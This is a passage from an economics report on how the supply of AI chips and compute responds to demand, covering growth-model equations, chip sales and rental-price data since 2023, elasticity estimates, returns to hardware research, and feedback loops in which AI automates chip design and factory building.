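Here $C$ is compute, $\iota$ is new orders and $q$ is the backlog of undelivered orders. Suppliers deliver $\mu q$ per year, owners scrap $s(C)$, and $\Gamma$ is the compute lost to the difficulties of rapid expansion. The model has similar equations for electricity, and buyers face upward-sloping supply curves for both compute and electricity.

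With an average wait of two years, $\mu$ is 0.5. If orders then rise from 10 to 20 units a year, deliveries rise to about 14 units a year after one year, 16 after two and 19 after four. This gradual rise suits orders to existing factories, which can begin delivering a little more almost at once. It is less suitable for a new fab, which produces nothing until it is finished.

A single equation also combines logic, memory, packaging and power, which works reasonably well when all four expand together but can't show what happens when only one does. Epoch AI acknowledges that the adjustment costs in *GATE* may not fully capture limits on chip manufacturing and electricity, and lists both as subjects for future work.

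Sellers of compute have no market power in any of the four approaches. Esposito and Zhang include markups of about a third, but on the products that firms make with AI; compute suppliers accept the market price. A modeller can't use these equations to study whether TSMC or a memory maker would hold back capacity to protect its profits.

These models also don't allow for overbuilding, such as the glut memory makers suffered after 2022. Households in Korinek and Suh's model know in advance when each task will become automatable. *GATE* has an optional setting in which the planner is unsure how far automation will go and learns over time. But the true path always leads to full automation, while every alternative the planner considers stops short of it. The planner can therefore be too pessimistic and build too little, but it can never discover that AI is less useful than it expected.

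### How much detail is worth adding?

The main argument for simple equations is that modellers can solve them. In *GATE*, the planner makes five independent choices a year for 160 years, so the computer has to optimise 800 numbers. If the planner also chose how much to invest in each of logic, memory and packaging plants, the total would rise to 1,280, which is still manageable.

Modeling uncertainty takes more computation, because the planner needs a different plan for everything it might learn. Competition between companies is even harder to model, because each company's best plan depends on the plans of the others. The computer has to find a set of plans in which each is best given the others, instead of one plan that is best overall.

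Adding detail also adds parameters, but some of them would be easier to measure than the ones they replaced. Nobody can look up the exponent of an adjustment-cost curve, but analysts publish estimates of wafer capacity, and chipmakers announce when their fabs will open.

A simple way to decide whether to model supply in more detail is to run the same model at Korinek and Suh's two extremes, once with compute fixed and once with compute adjusting immediately. The extra detail is probably worth adding if the results are as far apart as the wages of 1.6 and 14 in the earlier example, but it isn't if they are close, as they are for the wage after full automation.

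For predictions about the next ten years, the most useful addition to growth models would be a stock of chipmaking capacity that takes a few years to build. Yearly additions to compute could not exceed what existing factories can make. The supply curve for compute would be almost vertical in the short run and much flatter in the long run, and a chipmaker that overestimated demand could have an idle fab. Modeling the stages of production separately matters mainly for questions about a single stage, such as how much compute a subsidy for packaging plants would add.

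## How strongly have supply and prices responded since 2023?

Chipmakers have added compute very quickly since 2023, and for most of that time the price per unit of compute fell. But in the winter of 2025–26, rents for existing chips jumped and memory prices multiplied. Neither episode is enough by itself to estimate the elasticity of supply, because demand, chip designs and factory capacity were all changing at once.

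### How fast compute has grown

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further recently, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

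Chip companies rarely publish how many units they sell, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates sales from company revenue, chip prices and analysts' reports. It converts them to H100-equivalents using each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second. It counts chips when they are delivered, even if they are not yet running, and doesn't subtract chips that owners retire. Most of its 90 percent intervals span a factor of about two. Growth rates are more reliable than levels, because an error that stays the same every year cancels out. However, the data include AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024. These three supplied a quarter of the computing power recorded for the first quarter of that year, so comparing it with 2023 without adjusting for them would count existing producers' output as new supply.

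Better chips explain much of the surge in computing power sold in 2023. By Epoch AI's January 2026 estimates, Nvidia sold about 174,000 AI chips in the last quarter of 2022 and 466,000 a year later, 2.7 times as many. Their combined computing power rose more, by a factor of 5.8, because Nvidia had largely switched from the A100 to the H100, which performs about three times as many operations per second.

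The stock of compute grew faster than yearly sales for a while, but the two are now growing at about the same rate. The stock rose 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, compared with an average of 3.3-fold a year between 2022 and January 2026. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at that rate too.

Over the same year to mid-2026, the capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold. Both figures are based on the same chip sales, but the larger one uses an index that, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, also accounts for memory and communication between chips. An agent working through a long task has to fetch a lot of stored text from memory for every word it writes, so a chip with fast memory can serve more agents than its arithmetic speed suggests. In newer chips, memory and communication have improved more than arithmetic, which explains why the larger figure is about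 1.8 times the smaller one.

### The price of a chip and the price of performance

The average price of a chip can rise while compute gets cheaper. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of purchase prices.

| Chip | Price per chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | $12,000 | 0.32 | $38,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 1 | $25,000 |
| Nvidia H20, made for China | $12,000 | 0.15 | $80,000 |
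| AMD MI300X | $12,500 | 1.32 | $9,500 |
| Google TPU v6e | $4,059 | 0.93 | $4,400 |

The TPU looks especially cheap partly because its price is what Google pays its suppliers, which leaves out any profit for Google. The H20 looks expensive partly because export rules limited its arithmetic speed much more than its memory.

Epoch AI estimates that the average price of Nvidia's AI chips rose by 70 percent during 2023 as customers moved from the A100 to the H100, while the price per H100-equivalent fell by 22 percent. The estimates use a fixed price for each model, so both changes come from the shift in which models customers bought.

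The price of a particular chip may not fall at all. In July 2026, nearly four years after the first H100s shipped, single cards were on sale for $25,000 to $35,000, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026). Sellers ask more for a single card than cloud companies pay per card when buying thousands, so the bulk price may have fallen somewhat.

Rents are a better measure of scarcity. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the hourly rent of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38 percent, from a low of $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Most observers had expected it to keep falling as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived. The figures come from a monthly survey of more than 100 cloud companies, buyers and sellers, which SemiAnalysis checks against actual transactions.

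Advertised hourly prices are less informative because cloud companies usually leave them unchanged for long periods, so a rise in demand first reduces the number of available machines. In early 2026 customers could hardly find an H100 at any advertised price. By late 2026, on-demand rents ranged from about $2 to $12 an hour, with a median of $3.39 on one comparison site (Narahari, 2026, *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*). Amazon was charging $5.97 for capacity that customers reserve and pay for in advance (IntuitionLabs, 2025, *H100 Rental Prices Compared*, last updated October 2026). These prices are for different products, so they can't extend the contract series beyond March.

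The gap in rental prices between chip generations also widened. Tunguz, an investor, found that the B200, a Blackwell chip, cost $0.28 an hour more to rent than the older H200 in November 2025, when many new B200s had just come onto the market. By mid-2026 the gap was $1.80, because rents had risen for older chips but had risen more for newer ones.

Memory prices rose far more than rents. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of DRAM were on course to reach about four and five times their level of a year earlier. SK Hynix's 80 percent operating margin in the third quarter suggests memory stayed expensive. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of components, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new installations as a result. The memory shortage therefore reduced the supply of machines while growing use of AI agents increased demand,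 and both raised rents.

### Splitting spending into price and quantity

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate how much AI compute the United States used and what it was worth. They convert the electricity use of AI data centres into hours of chip use, based on each chip type's power draw and share of the total, and then multiply those hours by rental prices.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
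|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute | $37bn | $90bn | $219bn |
| Compute, in H100-equivalents | 1.09m | 3.41m | 10.7m |
| Spending per H100-equivalent | $33,900 | $26,500 | $20,500 |

Spending grew about 2.4-fold each year and raw compute about 3.1-fold, so spending per unit of compute fell by 21 to 23 percent a year. On these figures, growth in quantity more than accounts for the growth in spending.

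Korinek and McKelvey's quantity estimate of 10.7 million H100-equivalents seems fairly reliable, because a method using largely separate data gives a similar figure. Epoch AI's chip sales data imply an average world stock of around 12 million H100-equivalents during 2025, and its import data put 72 percent of AI compute in the United States, which implies a US stock of nearly 9 million.

The price estimate is much weaker. Korinek and McKelvey hold the rent of each type of chip constant over time, so their price falls only because newer chips do more work per dollar. If every chip's rent had also fallen by 20 percent in 2024, the price per unit would have fallen by 37 percent and spending would have doubled instead of growing 2.4-fold. If rents had risen by 38 percent, as the H100's did that winter, the price per unit would have gone up by 8 percent. The quantity of compute would be the same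 in both cases. Their 2025 price works out to $2.34 an hour if each unit ran all year, well above the $1.70 an H100 rented for in October, so they probably overstate spending that year.

They also used chip sales to estimate that global spending grew 291 percent in 2024 and 166 percent in 2025. Some of the difference in 2024 probably arises because the sales data begin in 2022 at the earliest. Omitting older chips makes the initial stock too small, so its growth appears too fast.

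Official statistics record actual purchases, but they don't separate AI from other computing. US investment in computers and related equipment grew at annualised rates of 104, 62 and 46 percent in the first three quarters of 2025, according to Carpinelli and colleagues.

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that AI output, adjusted for quality, grew about 24-fold a year. They assume that half of compute runs finished models, and for that half they use the price of a given level of test performance. The price per token fell 35-fold a year, but answers became 2.2 times as long, so the price per answer fell 16-fold. Spending rose about 2.4-fold, so output rose 39-fold. For research and training, they combine the 3.1-fold growth in compute with an estimate that better algorithms nearly triple what each operation achieves every year, which gives about ninefold growth.

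Only the 3.1-fold part of this growth came from adding hardware. The rest depends on better software and on two assumptions that Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge are uncertain: that AI companies' profit margins stayed about the same, and that higher test scores make AI proportionally more useful. A modeller who used the 24-fold figure to measure how chip supply responds to prices would wrongly attribute software gains to chip supply.

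### Why these growth rates don't give an elasticity

Dividing growth in quantity by the change in price does not measure how supply responds to price. With Korinek and McKelvey's figures for 2024, in logarithms, that ratio is 1.14 divided by −0.24, or about −4.7. Taken literally, this would mean that chipmakers supply more compute when they are paid less for it.

The supply curve used earlier, $X = \kappa p^{\eta}$, shows what went wrong. Taking changes in logarithms and dividing by the change in price gives

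$$\frac{\Delta \ln X}{\Delta \ln p} = \eta + \frac{\Delta \ln \kappa}{\Delta \ln p}$$

The scale of supply, $\kappa$, grew a great deal in 2024 because factories planned years earlier began production and designers released better chips. The data therefore fit very different elasticities, depending on how much supply would have grown at a constant price.

| Elasticity of supply | Growth in κ that would fit the 2024 data |
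|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.3-fold |
| 1 | 4.0-fold |
| 2 | 5.0-fold |

The rise in H100 rents between October 2025 and March 2026 is also a poor guide to the elasticity of supply, because buyers had ordered nearly all the chips added in that period before rents began to rise. Rents rose by 38 percent, while the stock of compute would have grown by about 49 percent at its usual pace. Dividing the log change in the stock by the log change in rents gives an elasticity of 1.2. But if the stock would have grown by 45 percent anyway, higher rents added less than 3 percent and the elasticity was about 0.08.

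Some of the growth in AI chip supply since 2023 also came from wafers and packaging lines that used to serve other products. An elasticity measured during that period would be too high for the years after this spare capacity runs out.

Prices can also understate scarcity. When customers can't get a machine at the advertised rent, the rent that would balance supply and demand must be higher. A price rise can temporarily increase demand if buyers expect further rises. SemiAnalysis describes cloud companies rushing to buy hardware before it gets more expensive.

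Measuring the elasticity requires an event that changed demand for compute but not the cost of making it. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a candidate because few chipmakers had planned for it, but the H100, a better chip design, arrived at almost the same time. Counting chips instead of operations removes much of the effect of the better design, but the 2.7-fold rise in Nvidia's unit sales still includes any increase it had already planned. Estimating the elasticity would therefore require Nvidia's earlier plans, the prices that large buyers actually paid, and data on several years of later deliveries.

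Export rules are another possible source of evidence. Chips that Nvidia designed for China made up around 15 percent of its sales while it could legally export them, according to Epoch AI, and the US government cut off that trade in about April 2025. The decision had nothing to do with production costs. But demand elsewhere was growing so fast that other buyers could soon absorb the freed capacity, which makes the effect of the cutoff hard to detect.

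Better price data are becoming available. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes hourly rental indexes for the A100, H100 and B200, which could show how rents react in the days after a popular AI model comes out. Quantity estimates are still quarterly and too imprecise to detect a response of a few percent.

Modellers such as Esposito and Zhang currently choose the elasticity instead of estimating it. *GATE* also relies on judgement when it calls the supply of compute "likely highly inelastic". The closest thing to direct evidence is the price of ordinary DRAM, a standard product whose design changed little while its price quadrupled. Even if output had risen 20 percent in response within the year, the elasticity would have been only about 0.13. But memory makers were also moving wafers from ordinary DRAM to the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips, so reduced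 supply caused part of the price rise.

### Testing the adjustment costs in *GATE*

*GATE* assumes that compute costs more the faster the economy adds it. The year 2025 severely tests this assumption because the stock of compute tripled. Chip sales added about 13 million H100-equivalents to a starting stock of just under 7 million. At the model's benchmark price of $30,000 each, these chips would have cost $400 billion without any adjustment costs. The next table shows their cost under the model's formula.

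| Values used in the formula | Stock updated once a year | Stock growing continuously |
|---|---|---|
| Presets | $15.6 trillion | $4.7 trillion |
| Mildest values in *GATE*'s range | $1.7 trillion | $1.0 trillion |

*GATE* updates its stock once a year, so its own prediction is $15.6 trillion of spending, or about a seventh of the world's output. The five largest American technology investors spent $381 billion in 2025, including buildings and servers for other purposes. Other companies' chip purchases were far too small to close the gap. The predicted spending is far too high even with the mildest values.

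This mismatch is hard to see because the model starts with too little compute. Its preset for the compute available to run AI at the start of 2025 is 10<sup>28</sup> operations a year, the equivalent of about 330,000 H100s. Epoch AI reduced this figure from estimates at least ten times higher because AI developers could not use all of that hardware. Epoch AI's later chip sales data imply a stock 20 times larger than the preset. With the preset and $381 billion of spending, the modeled stock grows 2.3-fold in a year, which looks reasonably close to the real tripling. But that growth adds only about half a million H100-equivalents, while chipmakers sold 13 million.

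Part of the problem is that the units don't match, because the formula counts better chips as faster expansion. If better chips accounted for half of the logarithmic growth in 2025, the number of chips in use grew only 1.7-fold. The average cost would then be about 6 times the cost without friction instead of 39 times, which still implies far more spending than companies reported.

The profits and any scarcity premium in the benchmark price can't explain the rest of the gap. To bring the model's prediction down to $381 billion, an H100 would have to cost about $730 without friction. Nvidia's production costs are about a quarter of its revenue, which would be $7,500 on a $30,000 chip. Some of that $7,500 is profit for TSMC and the memory makers, but not the nine-tenths needed to bring the cost down to $730.

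The remaining explanation is that supply expanded more easily than *GATE* assumes, because AI companies could take over factory capacity that had served phones and computers. The steep costs in *GATE* may become more realistic once little of that capacity is left to take over.

The presets don't match total spending in 2025, which tests how expensive fast growth is but not how supply responds to unexpected demand. With the presets, a 10 percent higher price raises yearly additions by only about 4 percent when the stock is tripling, and the jump in rents and memory prices in early 2026 is consistent with a response that weak. Chipmakers can expand quickly when they have planned for it and still be unable to deliver much more at short notice. A formula that raised costs only for growth beyond what suppliers had already planned could account for both the fast planned expansion and the weak short-notice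 response.

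## Can demand for AI, or AI itself, make chips better and cheaper?

Chipmakers can supply more compute by making more chips or by making better ones. Nvidia did both in 2023, when it sold far more AI chips than the year before and switched to the more powerful H100. To make twice as many chips, the industry needs roughly twice as many wafers, memory stacks and packaging lines. A better design requires research, but chipmakers can then use it in every chip of that type. Demand for AI can therefore lower the cost of compute over the years, because chip sales fund research, even while it pushes up today's price. AI systems may also do some of that research, or eventually build the factories.

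### Paying for better chips

In *GATE*, research raises hardware efficiency $H$, the number of operations per year that a dollar of new hardware provides:

$$\frac{\dot H}{H} = \theta\, H^{-\phi}\, R^{\lambda}\, \Lambda(H)$$

Here $R$ is yearly spending on hardware research and $\theta$ is its basic productivity. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much faster progress becomes when spending rises. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the spending doubles the pace. If it is 0.5, the pace rises by only 41 percent, perhaps because some teams duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\phi$ measures how much harder further gains become as chips improve. The last factor slows progress as $H$ approaches a physical maximum:

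$$\Lambda(H) = \frac{\ln H_{max} - \ln H}{\ln H_{max} - \ln H_0}$$

where $H_0$ is efficiency at the start. Suppose the maximum is 100 times today's efficiency. By the time chips are ten times better, this factor has cut the pace of progress in half. If the maximum is a million times today's efficiency, the same tenfold improvement slows progress by only a sixth.

The planner in the model chooses $R$, so research responds to demand. A design that makes compute 10 percent cheaper saves buyers $10 billion if they spend $100 billion a year and $100 billion if they spend $1 trillion, but it costs the same to develop in either case. Real companies have a weaker incentive than the planner because customers and rivals get part of the benefit. *GATE* has an optional setting for this, in which the planner ignores some of the value of research and spends too little on it.

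In *GATE*'s equation for effective compute, $C$, better software improves every installed chip, while better hardware comes only with new ones:

$$\dot C = C\,\frac{\dot S}{S} - \delta_Q C + I_q H S$$

Growth in software efficiency, $S$, multiplies the whole stock in the first term. Hardware efficiency appears only in the last term, which covers new purchases.

In this example, the stock starts at 100 units and there are no losses. The table shows how much larger effective compute is at the end of the year if either the chips on sale or the software becomes twice as efficient at the start.

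| Units bought during the year at the old efficiency | Gain from better hardware | Gain from better software |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 67% | 100% |
| 50 | 33% | 100% |
| 10 | 9% | 100% |

The first row resembles 2025, when the stock tripled. While the industry grows that fast, a better chip design has most of its effect within about a year of reaching customers, though this would take much longer in a mature industry.

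### How much research each improvement takes

The longest record of chip research concerns Moore's law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The paper measures the number of researchers by dividing the total research budgets of chip companies and equipment makers by the wage of skilled workers.

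Density grew by about 35 percent a year throughout while research effort rose 18-fold, so each researcher achieved less. In the 2017 version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues estimated that research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year between 1971 and 2014, halving every ten years. Over the period, productivity fell 8-fold under a narrower definition of relevant research and 26-fold under a broader one.

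Chips had the mildest diminishing returns to research of any case for which Bloom and colleagues could calculate them. Research productivity fell by 7 percent a year while chips improved by 35 percent, which corresponds to a $\phi$ of 0.2 when $\lambda$ is 1. The equivalent figure for the American economy as a whole is above 3. Productivity fell quickly in chips because companies did so much research, and Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips grew fast enough to justify the rising cost.

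Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* commentary on the paper objects to measuring progress in doublings. It argues that chips had become about 32 million times as dense since 1970, so the next doubling would add far more transistors than the first did and would naturally take more people. For the supply of compute, however, doublings are the natural unit, because each doubling of operations per dollar halves the cost of compute, no matter how many came before.

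Without a ceiling, $H$ eventually grows $\lambda/\phi$ times as fast as research spending. The record for Moore's law implies that $\lambda/\phi$ is about 5. But we can't infer $\lambda$ separately from that record, and the effect of a sudden surge in research depends on $\lambda$. The next table assumes that chips were improving by 35 percent a year and that research then doubles and stays at twice its old path. It shows how many times better chips are than they would otherwise have been.

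| Years after the surge | $\lambda$ = 1, $\phi$ = 0.2 | $\lambda$ = 0.5, $\phi$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 3.2 |

The two columns fit the history of Moore's law equally well. They also overstate the short-run response, because the equation includes no delay between an idea and a finished chip.

If chip companies respond to high demand by bidding for the same engineers, part of the extra money goes to higher salaries instead of more research. This is a reason to expect a sudden surge in demand to achieve less than the first column suggests.

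### Are chips still getting cheaper?

Thompson and colleagues base their doubts about future hardware progress partly on figures from Thompson and Spanuth (2021) for microprocessors, the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers. The table compares those figures with figures for Nvidia's AI chips, which come from spreading a single gain over nine years: Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016.

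| Chips | Period | Yearly fall in the price of a given performance | Yearly rise in performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors | 1994–2004 | 48% | 92% |
| Microprocessors | 2004–2008 | 29% | 41% |
| Microprocessors | 2008–2013 | 8% | 9% |
| Nvidia AI chips | 2016–2025 | 33% | 49% |

The 8 percent figure is disputed. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel argued in 2015 that the official price index had begun to miss much of the decline. Intel had largely stopped cutting the prices of older models when better ones came out, so an index that followed each model's price recorded little change even though buyers were getting more for their money. Speed measurements, which don't depend on that index, also show a slowdown. Microprocessor performance improved by 52 percent a year from 1994 to 2003 but only 4 percent a year from 2015 to 2018.

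Progress in AI chips has not slowed in the same way. Their cost for a given performance has halved about every 1.7 years, faster than the 2.5 years that Erdil and Besiroglu expected in 2023. Thompson and colleagues report a 45-fold gain in hardware efficiency for 2014–2023, which is nearly the same pace, at 53 percent a year. They argue that graphics chips kept improving for longer because designers could still change the architecture and trade clock speed for more parallel work. Both kinds of chip face the same limits as their parts approach the size of atoms.

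*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that chip technology could improve about 100-fold within the current approach, and about a millionfold in total if chips came close to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that an ordinary computing step must use. At 49 percent a year, a 100-fold improvement would take between 11 and 12 years. Under *GATE*'s formula, a ceiling at 100-fold would halve the pace of improvement by the time chips had improved tenfold. Because these estimates are largely about energy use, the cost of making chips could stop falling sooner.

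### Learning from production

Chips also become cheaper because manufacturers get better at making them. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow measured this in 1994 with data on seven generations of DRAM memory chips sold between 1974 and 1992. They found an average learning rate of 20 percent, which means that the cost of a chip fell by a fifth each time cumulative production doubled:

$$c(N) = c(1)\,N^{-0.32}$$

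where $N$ is cumulative production relative to some starting point. If a chip costs $100 at first, it costs $80 after production has doubled, $64 after it has doubled again, and $48 once ten times as many exist.

If chip costs fall with each doubling of cumulative production, high demand makes them fall faster, because large orders bring each doubling sooner. Memory is the largest component cost of an AI chip, so a 20 percent fall in memory prices would cut the chip's total component cost by about 13 percent.

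Thompson and colleagues consider learning by doing too small to matter for the long-run growth of compute. Irwin and Klenow found that little of the learning carried over from one generation of memory chips to the next, so each new generation starts near the top of its own cost curve. Learning can therefore make this year's chip cheaper by next year, but it contributes much less to progress over several generations. If manufacturers kept everything they had learned, the same learning rate would cut costs by almost 90 percent over a thousandfold increase in cumulative production, which is ten doublings.

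### AI as a chip designer

Computers have helped to design their successors for decades. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses chip design as an example of an older feedback loop, in which better chips run better design tools. When it discusses software, it identifies the new element as the share of the research that AI can do without people. The question of how large that share is also applies to chip research.

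So far, the documented gains from AI in chip design are modest. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. Google's ordinary design software found the same improvement, but only at a later stage. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. The scheduling method worked on Google's existing machines, whereas the circuit change could help only after Google made and installed new chips. Neither result measures how much AI speeds up chip research as a whole.

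Davidson and colleagues consider what would happen if AI did all of this research. They distinguish a chip technology loop, in which AI designs better chips, from a chip production loop, in which AI and robots build more of them. Both provide more compute, which makes AI more capable and lets more copies of it work on the next round of chip design and production. They also describe a third loop, in which AI develops better AI software.

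| Loop | Work that AI would take over | Main delay | Chance that the loop speeds up by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Months to train a model | about 50% | 10<sup>12</sup>-fold |
| Chip technology | Research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to make enough new chips | about 65% | 10<sup>6</sup>-fold |
| Chip production | Building, supplying and running factories | Years to build fabs | about 80% | 10<sup>5</sup>-fold with energy captured on Earth |

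Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough, and the percentages don't account for regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. They expect AI to take over software research first. Chip research is harder to automate because experienced researchers outside the AI companies pass much of the knowledge on to their apprentices, and because researchers have to test ideas in the physical world. Chip production would come last, since it also needs advanced robots.

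The two hardware loops overlap, because research can improve a manufacturing process so that the same fabs produce more chips. Some chip research also takes longer than other research to improve the chips being made. A factory can often start making a new Nvidia design right away, but a better lithography machine from ASML must first be built and installed in a fab.

### When does a feedback loop speed up?

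Suppose AI does all the research on chips, and the amount of research is proportional to $H$ because better chips run more AI researchers for the same money. Putting $R = kH$ into *GATE*'s equation and leaving out the ceiling gives

$$\frac{\dot H}{H} = \theta\, k^{\lambda}\, H^{\lambda - \phi}$$

If $\lambda$ is greater than $\phi$, progress speeds up as chips improve. If $\lambda$ is smaller, chips keep improving but at a falling rate, because each advance is harder than the last and the extra researchers don't fully make up for it.

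*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) states the same condition in terms of $r$, the number of times output doubles when total research so far doubles. In this equation $r$ is $\lambda/\phi$, and the loop speeds up if $r$ is above 1.

For chip technology, they start from historical data in which $r$ is about 5, the same as the ratio for Moore's law. They assume that thinking accounts for 60 percent of the inputs to chip research, which lowers $r$ to 3. They then double it to 6 because better chips let developers train more capable models as well as run more copies of them. They lower it to about 4 because the easiest improvements are gone, and somewhat further because experts warn that current technology is nearing its limits. They conclude that $r$ is still well above 1.

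The step from 5 to 3 assumes that extra thinking can partly make up for a lack of laboratories, machines and test wafers. If it can't, physical experiments would limit the loop much more. For example, if a project takes six months of thinking and six months of making and testing trial chips, AI that does the thinking 100 times faster would still leave just over six months of work, so research would be less than twice as fast. AI could save more time by choosing better experiments or replacing some of them with simulations, but we can't tell how much from an estimate of $r$ based on past data, because people and equipment grew together in that period.

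Even a high $r$ can't make chips improve without limit in a short time. With $\lambda$ at 1 and $\phi$ at 0.2, each doubling of $H$ takes 57 percent as long as the one before, so if the first took two years, $H$ would become infinite after 4.7 years. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this can't happen unless the time needed to go around the loop rapidly approaches zero, though growth can still be faster than exponential without becoming infinite.

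For chips, each cycle of the loop involves designing a chip, making and installing it in large numbers, and using it for the next round of research. Davidson and colleagues estimate that factories can start making a new design within weeks but need about a year to produce as many chips as already exist. At the compute stock's recent growth rate, that would take about nine months. AI would have to shorten manufacturing time for the loop to run much faster.

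The loops also reinforce each other. Effective compute is hardware times software, so their growth rates add up. If a 1 percent increase in research eventually improves chips by 0.6 percent and software by 0.6 percent, neither loop would speed up alone, but the two would speed up together because their combined $r$ is 1.2. Davidson and colleagues therefore put the chance of acceleration at about 75 percent for software and chip technology together, and 90 percent when chip production is included. These estimates are not independent, because both hardware loops would be weaker than expected if extra compute added little to AI's abilities.

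*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth in the model accelerates if this loop and the technological ones are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, output becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and only 5 percent of the research in other sectors. With software research fully automated, the result therefore requires little automation of chip research. Because real production takes time, the six-year figure is better read as a sign of strong acceleration than as a forecast of when it would happen.

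### Robots that build factories

An AI that designs chips still needs people to build the fabs. In the chip production loop, robots take over this work, along with mining, transport and equipment manufacturing. Davidson and colleagues argue that $r$ is at least about 1 for this loop, because twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones. Any improvement in the robots raises $r$, as in the growth models Erdil and Besiroglu review, where better technology increases the output of machines that can already reproduce themselves. Scarcer raw materials lower it, although innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

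*The industrial explosion* argues that fully automated factories could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology. Before then, it suggests, AI would direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In chipmaking, this guidance might ease the shortage of experienced fab staff long before capable robots exist.

Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, an interview with a physicist, also gives a doubling time of roughly a year. The estimate uses input-output tables, which record how much steel, electricity, machinery and other goods each industry buys from the others. If labour were free, the economy could grow only as fast as its machines and buildings could produce more machines and buildings, and that rate can be calculated from the tables.

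Annual doubling would be extraordinary for most industries, though not for AI compute.

| | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|
| AI compute stock, recent growth | 9 months |
| Automated economy, estimated | 1 year |
| Robot production, recent growth | 3 years |
| Advanced chip capacity, normal growth of 14% a year | 5 years |

Once AI companies have little capacity left to take over from other customers, growth in the number of chips depends on the process in the last row. Robots would have to make that process about five times faster to match the estimate for an automated economy.

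Construction time makes this harder. As an illustration, take an economy that would double every year if new factories opened the moment builders started them. If each factory instead opens after a delay of $T$ years, the growth rate $g$ satisfies

$$g = 0.69\,e^{-gT}$$

because the factories opening today reflect what a smaller economy could afford to start $T$ years ago.

| Construction delay | Doubling time |
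|---|---|
| None | 1.0 year |
| 6 months | 1.3 years |
| 2 years | 2.0 years |
| 3 years | 2.4 years |

A delay typical of chip fabs would therefore slow growth a great deal but not prevent it. Shorter delays are possible in principle. Davidson and colleagues point out that a population of fruit flies, each with its own small brain, can double within days. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, so computers that can might take longer to reproduce.

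The supply of robots is a more immediate constraint. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that output can't grow much faster than its current trend until new factories open. Most components are plentiful, but high-precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a robot's joints move precisely, limit production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. That is 30 times current production, so output could double every year for almost five years before reaching the limit. Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise the limit in the meantime.

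According to the interview, scarce raw materials would not be a hard barrier, but this is only partly reassuring for chips, because chipmaking depends less on the total amount of steel or copper than on a few very complex machines. Robots that assemble a fab from finished parts would shorten only the last stage. To double the number of fabs every year, robots would also have to make the lithography machines, and the specialised equipment that produces them, at the same pace.

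## How does a supply response change the predicted transition?

Restrepo's model leaves out the cost of making compute, so we can't use it to determine whether people would keep paying for more. The illustration below adds that cost to the earlier economy of bookkeepers and repairers, again with invented numbers. People now buy compute with part of the economy's output, and they stop adding to the stock if the return is too low.

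### When does compute keep growing?

A new unit of compute costs $c$, and a fraction $d$ of the stock wears out each year. People discount the future at a rate $r$. If consumption is constant, owning a unit for a year costs $c(r+d)$, and investors add compute as long as a unit rents for more than that per year.

The rental price falls as the stock grows, but only until firms have automated all bottleneck work. From then on, an extra unit of compute always adds $A$ to yearly output, because firms can expand every bottleneck task together. Compute therefore grows without bound only if

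$$\frac{A}{c} > r + d$$

With $d$ at 30 percent and $r$ at 3 percent, the threshold is 0.33, so a unit of compute has to earn a third of its price every year, however much compute the economy already has.

If $A/c$ is lower, the stock stops growing while the rental price is still above $A$, so people still do some of the bottleneck work. In the two-task economy, $A$ is 0.25. If a unit of compute costs 1, the stock settles at about 230 units, below the 400 at which firms would start to automate repairs. The wage is 0.76, and labour keeps half of all income. Engineers know how to automate repairs, but firms don't find it worthwhile. Thompson and colleagues had this kind of outcome in mind when they warned that compute might stay bounded.

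Above the threshold, the growth rate depends on how willing people are to postpone consumption. Economists measure this with the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. Long-run growth is

$$g = \sigma\left(\frac{A}{c} - d - r\right)$$

When $A/c$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.5, output grows by 8.5 percent a year. Sustaining this growth requires spending 77 percent of output on compute, mostly to replace what wears out.

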